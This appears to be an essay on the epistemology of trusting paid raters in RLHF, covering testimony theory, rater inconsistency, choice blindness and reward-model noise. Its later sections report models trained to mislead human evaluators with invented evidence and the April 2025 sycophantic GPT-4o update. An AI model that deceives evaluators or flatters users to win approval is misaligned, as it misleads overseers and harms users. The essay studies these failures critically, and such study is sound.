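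Pigden's point about collective experience also applies inside a firm. The manager who decides to train on the ratings may know about the checks only from her staff's reports. A local reductionist can accept this if the manager has reason to trust her staff.

**Learning a language.** Coady also argued that people couldn't learn a language if most of what others said were false. Pigden doubts this, because a community could systematically lie to outsiders about its religion and anthropologists would still understand the stories. Fricker adds that even if a language needs some honesty to survive, this doesn't limit how often any one speaker lies. Coady's argument, if sound, still gives a developer no reason to trust raters, because English would survive even if every rater clicked at random.

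A passer-by tells a traveller that his hotel is three blocks down the road. The traveller knows nothing about the passer-by, yet he seems justified in believing him. Local reductionists appear to deny this. Some reply that the traveller has more evidence than he seems to, such as what he knows about the setting. Shogenji would appeal to the traveller's past experience with other strangers.

A developer can ask the same rater a hundred questions before relying on any of the answers, while the traveller has only one question and little time. But the traveller will find out whether the passer-by was right after walking three blocks, whereas the developer in the brother case could train on B for years without finding out whether B was right.

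*A Theory of Epistemic Trust and Testimony*, a master's thesis by Christopoulos (2019), makes the related objection that reductionists over-intellectualise everyday life. If you ask someone at a bus stop whether the bus has gone, you don't need a theory of why they would know. The objection is fair for everyday questions like this, but it is reasonable to ask a company for its reasons for trusting raters before it buys a million ratings.

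A three-year-old learns from her parents but hasn't confirmed enough of what they say to have good reasons to trust them. If condition (a) applies to everyone, it seems she can't justifiably believe them. Shogenji replies that the child has more evidence than we might think. To learn what "dog" means, she must have heard people say it when dogs were around, and those experiences are also evidence that people tell the truth. Others exempt children from the condition.

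This objection doesn't help a firm, because a firm can't use inexperience as an excuse. The reward model is the closest thing to a child here. Fricker calls someone a simple truster if they believe whatever they hear because they have no idea that a speaker might be wrong. Standard training likewise fits the reward model to whatever ratings it gets. That training has no separate step for checking whether a rater knew what they were doing, so the developer's staff have to check.

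Fricker expects hearers to notice a dishonest tone or manner. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) argues from psychological research on deception that this hardly helps them spot falsehoods, and that people who monitor speakers form beliefs no more reliably than people who trust blindly. Other philosophers read the evidence differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

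If Michaelian is right, developers lose little, because they never see a rater's face anyway. They can compare ratings with known facts, which doesn't require skill at detecting liars. His result is a bigger problem for non-reductionists who want hearers to stay alert to defeaters, because people who can't spot the signs of a lie will miss that kind of defeater.

### The charge of gullibility

Reductionists in turn accuse non-reductionists of allowing people to believe almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of their examples. In one, you read a claim by an anonymous blogger on a website you have never visited. In the other, which comes from Lackey, you see a group of aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence against either claim, so non-reductionists seem to allow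 you to believe both, which most people would think foolish.

A non-reductionist can say that everyone knows some bloggers are careless, and that this knowledge is already a defeater. That seems reasonable, but it makes the presumptive right much weaker than it sounded. This reply also works less well for the aliens, because nobody knows whether they write diaries, novels or jokes, and so there is no bad record to cite.

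The charge is more serious for a developer than for someone reading a blog, because an overly trusting reader ends up with one false belief, while an overly trusting developer passes its mistakes on to the reward model. Fricker suggests that we should be slower to believe someone without checking when it matters a lot whether they are right. By that standard, a developer should be slower than almost anyone to trust a rater without checking.

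### An argument that the presumption lapses for paid, anonymous ratings

Even someone who accepts a presumptive right in ordinary conversation might doubt that it extends to ratings. Suppose that the rater in the brother case earns a fixed sum for each item and that the developer knows them only by a number. With some help from Hume and Burge, a reductionist could argue as follows:

1. It is reasonable to presume that a speaker is right only while the usual influences that keep people truthful and careful are at work.
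2. A rater paid by the item earns as much for a careless judgment as for a careful one, and can earn more per hour by being careless.
3. The developer can't question the rater, so it can't find out whether they thought about the answer.
4. The rater bears no cost for a mistake, because nobody will trace bad advice back to them.
5. The usual influences are therefore missing or weak.
6. So the developer may not presume that the rating is right, and needs positive reasons to believe it.

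Reid would have objected to premise 1. He thought that people tell the truth by nature and need a motive to lie, and the rater has no obvious motive to lie about the brother. But the main worry is that a rater can skip the work of forming an opinion, without any wish to deceive. A friend who tells you who won last night's game already knows the result, and making up a different one would take him more effort. A rater usually has no opinion about the two answers until someone pays them to form one, and forming it is most of the work.

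Premise 2 is easy to overstate. Hume says that we suspect witnesses who "have an interest in what they affirm", but a rater paid by the item usually has an interest in finishing, not in whether B beats A. That makes careless ratings more likely but doesn't by itself push them towards either answer. Many people also take pride in their work, however they are paid.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on how the developer collects judgments. Contractors who write critiques give reasons that someone can question, but a rater who can only click gives none. Clicks also lack the tone of voice and hesitation that listeners ordinarily rely on.

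As stated, premise 4 is false of many raters. Raters can lose work if they do it badly or have an AI do it. Hume put most trust in witnesses who had a reputation to lose and were reporting public events, where a lie would be sure to come out. Raters face a similar risk only where the developer can recognise a mistake. They have reason to be careful about a medicine dose that someone may check, but much less reason in the case of the brother, because nobody could show that they were wrong.

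With these corrections, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that a developer can't presume a rater is right when the developer pays by the item, collects only clicks, and has no way to detect mistakes on the question at hand. The argument weakens as the developer changes more of these conditions.

### The non-reductionist's answer

Non-reductionists can accept all these facts and keep their theory. They would say that the developer had a presumptive right to believe the rater, but that the pay, the silence and the lack of consequences defeat it. Burge's version allows for this directly, because he lets hearers presume sincerity only if they have no special reason to suspect other interests.

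Paying raters by the item gives a developer a reason to doubt them. Whether that reason defeats the presumption that they are trustworthy depends on how strong it has to be. Fricker distinguishes evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from a circumstance that merely makes it unsafe to assume the speaker is trustworthy. Paying by the item is the weaker kind of reason, because it doesn't show that any particular rating is wrong. If only strong evidence of untrustworthiness can defeat the presumption, the developer may go on believing its raters. Non-reductionists who want to avoid that result have to count weaker doubts as well.

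The developer also can't avoid needing positive reasons by not thinking about the conditions raters work under. On Graham's account of Burge, a hearer can keep the right to believe after conditions become abnormal, as long as she has no reason to think they have. For instance, a traveller who doesn't know he has wandered into a town of practical jokers may still be justified in believing what they tell him. But the developer has reason to think its conditions are abnormal, because it, or a data company working for it, set the pay, designed the screen and replaced the raters' names with numbers.

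So if non-reductionists count weaker doubts as defeaters, both camps will tell the developer to investigate before it believes the ratings. They will accept much the same evidence, but they can still disagree about how much is enough. Suppose the developer switches to hourly pay, asks raters to write a sentence explaining each choice, and finds that they take their time and write sensible explanations. A non-reductionist could say this answers the doubts, so the developer may now believe B is the better advice. Fricker would say the developer needs more evidence, because the raters are evidently trying, but people who try hard are often wrong about other people's families.

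The non-reductionist could reply that this common knowledge about families is itself a defeater. The two would then disagree only about cases where nobody knows how well people judge. Suppose raters must choose which of two condolence messages would better comfort a stranger, and nobody has studied how well people do this. A non-reductionist will trust careful ratings because there is no bad record to cite, while a reductionist will first want evidence that people choose well.

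The reductionist has the better case for requiring positive reasons when it is a developer who trusts the rater. The most persuasive objections to reductionism were that ordinary people have too little time, experience or opportunity to find such reasons, but a developer has more of all three. If it can't find any reason to think that raters are good at choosing condolence messages, it can still train on their choices as an experiment, but it shouldn't claim that the resulting model gives better comfort.

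### Hybrid views

Several philosophers have tried to combine the two positions. Some, including Elizabeth Fricker in her later work, require adults to have positive reasons for trust but exempt young children. That exemption makes no difference to a developer, but other ways of combining the positions do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lackey holds that a hearer needs some positive reasons that don't come from testimony, but they only have to be good enough to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. The speaker must also be reliable in fact. Two developers might run the same modest checks with the same results, though one happens to have hired good raters and the other has hired people who are good only at passing such checks. On Lackey's view, only the first is justified in believing its ratings.

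This seems to describe correctly what has gone wrong at the second developer. It is less useful as advice, because neither developer can tell whether it is the first or the second. Each can only look for better evidence, which a reductionist would have advised from the start.

Goldberg and Henderson are non-reductionists, so they don't require the hearer to have positive reasons for trust, but they do require her to be on the lookout for defeaters. She must be likely to notice a defeater if there is one, so having noticed nothing wrong isn't enough. A developer can apply this to itself by asking what would happen if one of its raters started clicking at random tomorrow. If the ratings would go into training just as before, the developer isn't on the lookout, even if every rater is doing honest work today.

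Fricker had argued twelve years earlier that a duty to stay alert is hardly different from a duty to assess the speaker. This is more obviously true of a firm than of a person. A person can notice a speaker's manner while listening, but a firm has to set up a check that would catch random clicking. If the check runs for a while and catches nothing, that is a positive reason to think the raters aren't clicking at random. So when a firm stays alert to defeaters, it tends to produce some of the evidence that reductionists ask for.

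According to Christopoulos, a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker only when the environment is not friendly enough. He defines friendliness as how safe the hearer thinks it is to believe what people say in that setting, divided by how much the hearer has at stake. He gives no units, so nobody could calculate it, but the idea fits how people behave, since they would trust a stranger more readily about which bus to take than about which drug to take.

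Christopoulos measures stakes by what matters to the hearer, who in this case is the developer. A developer that didn't care whether its advice broke up families would have little at stake, and would therefore need fewer reasons to believe its raters. That is the wrong result, because users would suffer from a mistake. His view gives more sensible results for ratings if the users' stakes count too.

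### Four tests

The debate leaves four questions to ask about any reason a developer gives for believing its raters.

1. **Are there positive reasons?** It isn't enough that nobody has complained about the raters or caught them cheating. Something has to make it more likely that they are right.
2. **Do the reasons rest on something other than testimony?** A strict reductionist would allow no testimony anywhere in the chain. A developer can reasonably settle for less, and use reference works and its own staff's reports if it has good grounds to trust them. But it can't rely on the word of the raters themselves, or of others who are open to the same doubt.
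3. **Do they concern this kind of judgment?** A rater can be excellent at checking doses and poor at advising families.
4. **Has the developer answered the defeaters?** These include any that it created itself, for instance through the way it pays.

Suppose a developer trusts its ratings of family advice because the company selling them says its raters are excellent. That is a positive reason of a sort, but it fails the second test unless the developer has independent grounds to trust the company. If the developer has watched the raters solve arithmetic problems, it has its own evidence, but not about how well they judge family advice. And if it had good evidence last year that they gave sound family advice, but has since started paying them by the item, it needs to check whether they still take the same care.

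## Whether raters know their own preferences

A developer needs evidence that a rater can judge medicine doses or family advice, but to learn which of two answers the rater prefers, it seems to need only evidence that the rater is sincere. If you sincerely say that you prefer tea to coffee, others normally accept it without asking how you know. Philosophers call this special standing first-person authority. Even Elizabeth Fricker, who wants hearers to have reasons for trusting a speaker, lets them assume that people are right about their own tastes.

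First-person authority is most plausible for what someone thinks or wants right now, and weaker for why they want it or what they will want next week. The rater in the brother case may well know that they lean towards B as they click. But a developer that trains on the click will apply it for months, in conversations the rater never saw. The developer therefore needs the preference to last and to rest on something other answers can share, such as kindness, rather than on B's position on the screen.

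### How an honest rating can mislead

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect any preference. They draw on about sixty years of research on how people answer questions.

Some people answer without having an opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier answers barely predicted the later ones, which suggested that many people had no view. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes a great deal when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option. A rater with no view still has to choose one if the interface offers only A and B.

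Other people have relevant thoughts but no ready verdict. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. Their answer can depend on how the question is asked. People react differently to a treatment when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. They may also choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher score. A rater with no settled ranking may sincerely give different answers at different times. After reading about a family torn apart by secrets, they may think first of the parents and pick A. After a conversation about a betrayed confidence, they may think first of the brother and pick B.

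Vague instructions can mislead a developer even when raters have firm preferences. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. One worker might have taken it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on.

Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, and would improve the questions where raters construct their preferences or read the criteria differently. They would keep genuine preferences for training even when they conflict. A developer with only one rating per item can't tell which of these a rating reflects.

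### Conflicting scores on similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets to see how often people contradict themselves. The first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants scored the models' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100, by their own values.

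Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning that the same person had rated. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They accepted pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, and counted a conflict if the person's two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

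The paper reports conflicting scores in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7 per cent). The median rater had conflicting scores on 56.4 per cent of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7 per cent in PluriHarms. A check in the appendix, using a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, found conflicts in 54.9 per cent of pairs overall. In one case, a rater wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the rater scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100.

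Many of these conflicts may not be real. In PRISM, the researchers matched the prompts, but participants were scoring the answers. Only 65 of the 136 conflicts involved identical answers. In the other 71, the rater scored different answers differently, as a good rater often should. The larger pool is open to the same doubt, because PRISM's participants scored up to four answers to each opening message, which produced tens of thousands of pairs with the same prompt but different answers.

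The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked about pupils' personal details and not just their grades. A large gap between the two ratings could then be the right response. By the appendix's classification, about 106 of the 240 conflicts were cases where the rater gave the higher harm rating to the prompt the researchers also thought more harmful.

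The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. People's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons. The share was only 5 per cent for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, but 24.2 per cent for two requests to run a nuclear reactor with its safety systems overridden. One person scored the reactor requests 100 and 0. But even these two requests may not mean quite the same thing. One was about increasing reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other was about maximising power output, which sounds a little less like sabotage. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that others might disagree.

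### What lies behind the conflicts

The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences. One of those 14 involved a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the person scored 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind. The researchers attributed four more cases to confusion about the task and considered one a genuine preference that hadn't settled.

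They based these labels mainly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the subject of the exchange, so they labeled all 18 cases of small talk non-attitudes. But someone might like a greeting for its friendliness one day and find it bland another. The researchers admit that they can't observe what people were thinking, and that a very unstable preference could look like no preference. They selected the cases because the scores conflicted, so the 44 can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

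Some of the 44 cases may not be changes over time, because the person may have seen both copies at once. After the opening exchange, Kirk and colleagues showed people two answers from the same model side by side, and a model sometimes gives the same answer twice. In one case, the model's reply to a thank-you message mentioned tips on investing. That exact reply is unlikely to have come up in two separate conversations, so the person probably saw both copies together. They scored one copy 100 and the other 50. If the slider started at 50, they may have scored only one of them.

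### Whether filtering out inconsistent raters helps

The paper's best-known result is that filtering out the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of the PluriHarms prompts. "Inconsistent" has a special meaning here. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

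inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance if the rater's scores were grouped at random

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to the spread of scores. Most raters had a ratio below 1, so their scores were not simply random.

The ratio doesn't measure whether a rater would give the same score again, and it can penalise careful raters. Suppose two people rate five prompts about drugs, from a question about side effects to a request for help with making them. One scores every prompt 90, and the other scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If their other scores are similar, the second person gets the higher ratio, even though they noticed how much the prompts differed. Filtering could remove people who read closely and keep those who react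 to the topic. This might help explain why the less "inconsistent" half gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average.

The 18.6 per cent is hard to reconstruct too. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority's verdict. When they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 per cent. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed for 11. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent, so the 18.6 per cent may be this sum, even though only the 17 changes come from filtering out inconsistent raters. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would have changed if the researchers had removed half the raters at random. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, on which almost any change of raters could change the verdict of a five-person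 panel.

Ghafouri and colleagues show that the same person sometimes gives the same thing very different scores, and that this isn't confined to a few bad raters. Their figures don't show how much of the data used to train chatbots reflects no preference.

### Asking the same question twice

A simpler test is to show someone the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them came back after three days and repeated some comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 per cent. The figure was 73.9 per cent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better".

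To see what 68 per cent means, suppose that a rater has a usual favourite in each pair and picks it with probability p each time. The chance that they choose the same answer twice is:

p² + (1 − p)²

A rater who repeats 68 per cent of their choices could be picking their usual favourite four times out of five, since the chance of making the same choice twice would then be 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Such a rater can have a real preference even though any single click is a rather poor guide to it. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and the calculation ignores ties. The people in the sample were also judging answers to their own questions, so a paid rater judging answers to a stranger's questions might well be less consistent.

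People give more consistent answers when they can see what they are judging. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked raters to score how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they scored the same pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, but the result suggests that the 68 per cent isn't just due to people clicking carelessly on every task.

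### Choice blindness

People can also fail to recognise their own choices, which psychologists call choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on this, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. People missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that appeared only in the face they had rejected.

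Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on raters. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of each worker's choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to explain why it was better. The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. One rater had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

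The raters may have noticed more than this suggests. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater's written explanation said the answer wasn't the one they had chosen. Nine people who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, and 40 per cent of all participants showed some awareness of them. Some may have assumed the website had made a mistake. The swaps were also hard to spot, because the page no longer showed the two answers side by side and some pairs may have been quite similar.

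Wu made the swap after the raters had clicked, so it didn't affect their choices. A rater who didn't notice the swap may still have had good reasons for the original choice. The experiment therefore can't show that the original choices were wrong, or that the raters would have chosen differently on another day, which Wu leaves for future work.

Some evidence suggests that the original preferences survived. In 69 of the 200 cases, the rater's explanation fitted the answer they had really chosen, even though it was no longer on screen. The explanation fitted the swapped answer in 42 cases and was too vague to tell in 71. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated faces on a ten-point scale and then saw some of their ratings altered by three points. They missed about 41 per cent of the changes. But when the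 researchers admitted the trick and asked for the original ratings, people gave the altered one in only 3 per cent of trials. However, Wu cites experiments in which people who accepted a swapped face or a reversed political opinion later moved towards it. An interface that showed raters the wrong choice might therefore change what they prefer.

Choice blindness counts against trusting raters' accounts of their own reasons. Explanations for unnoticed swaps were as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write, so asking for written explanations is a weak check that raters have thought about their choices. A sensible explanation shows that the rater can defend an answer, but they may have picked it for another reason. In the earlier terms, a rater can be a poor informant about why they chose an answer and still be a useful instrument for detecting which answer they like.

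A rater's choice may still reflect something other than the quality of the options. In a 1977 study that Wu recounts, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position. The researchers could have found the cause by rearranging the stockings, but not by asking for better explanations.

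### What unstable ratings do to a reward model

If raters sometimes click against their usual preference, the usual test of a reward model may barely show it. That test measures accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' data, reversed some at random, and trained reward models on the result. For the smaller of the two models, reversing 10% of the ratings lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5.

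The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain this. Say 80 per cent of ratings favour B, so that the formula puts B about 1.39 points ahead of A. If one rating in ten is reversed at random, the share for B becomes:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

B now leads by only 1.05 points, but it still wins, so the accuracy test gives the same result for this pair. The same is true at any random error rate below a half, although the gap between the scores shrinks. In the experiment, the average gap halved once about 16 per cent of ratings were reversed for the smaller model and about 33 per cent for the larger one.

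Occasional random slips are therefore less harmful than they sound, because the reward model can still learn which answer people usually prefer. But the developer can learn very little about how many slips there were from the reward model's accuracy or from the scores it gives. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers, and judged the picks with a second model trained on the original ratings. Even with half the training ratings reversed, which leaves no information about what people prefer, the reward model gave its picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, while the second model rated them no better than random picks.

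Errors do more harm on close calls, where raters are least consistent. Wu found that reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps did almost as much damage as reversing half of all pairs at random. That is a worst case, since an undecided rater would get some close pairs right.

Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that long periods of distressing work could change what raters reward, perhaps in the same way for everyone on a project. If so, more ratings from the same people in the same conditions would make the developer more confident of the wrong result. They haven't yet tested this hypothesis.

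### What consistency tests can show

A developer can test consistency in several ways.

| Test | What the developer does | What a changed answer may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Shows the same pair again some days later | The rater has no settled preference, has changed their mind, or clicked carelessly |
| Rewording | Asks the same thing in other words | The wording influenced the rater, or it changed the question |
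| Reversed order | Moves B from the right to the left | The rater favours one side, or the answer they read first |
| Transitivity | Has the rater compare A with B, B with C, and A with C | The rater judged the pairs by different standards |

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats for each rater, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat so that raters don't just remember what they clicked. This is usually enough to identify raters who choose at random, but not to rank the rest. If a developer dismissed everyone who matched their earlier choices on fewer than 14 of 20 repeats, someone who clicks at random between two answers would pass about 6 per cent of the time, while a rater who repeats 68 per cent of their choices would be dismissed nearly half the time.

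Rewording a prompt to test a rater's consistency raises the same problem as the two reactor prompts. *(De)Noise* (2024) distinguishes consistency over time from consistency across similar cases, and points out that someone has to decide which cases are similar. If the developer and the rater disagree about that, the rater can fail the test by noticing a difference that the developer missed.

Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, recommends the transitivity test because it is less open to the biases of repeating items. In the brother case, suppose C is an answer that asks how much money is involved. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit all three choices. Using the test only once is weak evidence, because the three choices can come out in eight ways and only two are circular, so someone clicking at random will pass three times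 out of four. With ten separate sets of three answers, the chance of passing them all falls to about 6 per cent.

When a rater fails a consistency test by answering the same question differently the second time, the developer still doesn't know which answer to believe. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts for subjectivity and later scored them again. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier ones at only 0.58 and 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, although the raters had barely agreed the first time. They may have come to understand the task better, in which case the developer should prefer the later scores. Similarly, a rater who picks A in a hurry and B after an hour's thought has probably learned something about what they value.

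Passing a consistency test also doesn't show that the rater is judging what the developer wants judged. A rater who always picks the answer on the right will pass a repetition test if the developer keeps the answers in the same order. Reversing the order would expose this habit, but neither test will expose a rater who understands the question differently from the developer. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "least likely to start a quarrel" will choose the same answer each time, whichever side it is on, and will genuinely prefer it. If the developer wanted to know which answer gives the user the most useful information, these choices are consistent evidence about a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency tests miss this problem and recommend interviews with raters. The developer would learn more by asking this rater what they think "helpful" means than by showing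 them the two answers a third time.

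## Whether raters can judge the answers they are shown

A rater can understand the question as the developer meant it, answer sincerely, and still pick the worse answer. Suppose a rater has to choose the more accurate of two answers that recommend different doses of a children's painkiller. If the rater has two minutes, no medical training and no permission to look anything up, they will probably pick the answer that sounds more like a pharmacist, and sincerely think it is better. But Fricker's definition of a trustworthy speaker requires competence as well as sincerity, and this rater isn't competent to judge the dose.

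Goldman (2001) gives an example in *Experts* of how a lack of competence defeats testimony. You sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of the passing cars. You seem justified in believing him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. He may not be lying, but you no longer have any reason to think he is right.

A developer is well placed to notice this kind of reason to doubt a rater's judgment, because the developer often decides how long raters have and whether they may search the web or run a program.

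### Facts inside a judgment of merit

Nobody has to look up a dose in the brother case, so it may seem to test only the rater's values. But a rater who picks B might be reasoning like this:

1. The better advice is whichever is more likely to stop the borrowing without dividing the family.
2. A private talk is more likely to do that than telling the parents.
3. So B is the better advice.

The first premise is about values and the second is a prediction. A rater who gets such predictions right 60 per cent of the time will pick the better answer by their own standard only 60 per cent of the time, however good that standard is. The developer may also misread a mistaken choice of B as a sign that the rater puts a brother's privacy above the parents' interests, when the rater has only misjudged how brothers react.

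Raters can also be wrong about what the AI system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater who assumes the car will always steer perfectly prefers the short road. If the car steers badly, training it on that preference could send it over the cliff, even though the rater never wanted to trade safety for speed.

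They tested whether such beliefs affect preferences. Some people watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than people who had seen the good driving did. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Each group had 46 people after quality checks, and the analysis used only answers that people had given with extreme confidence.

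The experiment supports the claim that raters' beliefs about a system can change their ratings, but it can't show how large the effect is for chatbots. In the brother case, a rater might see little risk in B because they think the chatbot always checks for a history of violence before it recommends a private talk. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of what the system currently does. This would correct raters' beliefs about the chatbot, but not their beliefs about brothers.

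### Answers trained to win approval

When raters approve of bad answers, training makes the system produce more answers like them, whereas a thermometer that reads too high doesn't change the weather. This gives a developer a special reason to doubt even raters who have done well in the past.

Suppose a rater checks 100 wrong answers, 90 with obvious mistakes and 10 with subtle ones, and catches only the obvious mistakes. Training then removes the obvious mistakes because raters marked them down. The system is now much better, but the same rater, working just as carefully, goes from catching 90 per cent of the mistakes to catching none. If training had instead removed only 70 of the obvious mistakes and turned the other 20 into subtle ones, raters would approve 30 wrong answers rather than 10.

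The rater judged earlier answers accurately, but that record doesn't show that the rater can judge the new ones, because the model has since been trained on which answers the rater accepts.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a computer program. The researchers hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering to judge the first task, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students who knew Python to judge the second, with ten minutes per program. Raters earned more for correct judgments, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

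| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | Raters' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

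Training barely made the models more accurate. On the questions, one group of raters had an error rate above the roughly 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Some faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote for them.

These results are no longer good evidence of what RLHF does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and question only whether this experiment demonstrated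 it.

Before the training, raters had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, and they were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. Bugs in the training can't explain those errors either. A developer that sets similar limits should expect raters to make many mistakes even when they judge a system that nobody has trained to win approval.

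### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case from a widely used product came the following year. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

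OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and thought that several changes might have played a part, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from these ratings.

The second way is better documented. Before releasing the new version of GPT‑4o, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,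 a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI had already admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

The users may have been right about what they liked. Someone who asks whether to send his boss a furious message may enjoy being told to send it, and may click thumbs up before the boss has replied. OpenAI mistakenly treated such clicks as evidence that an answer had helped.

### How people rate flattering answers

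Experiments since then have mostly found that people like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated such answers 9 per cent higher in quality than less flattering ones, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

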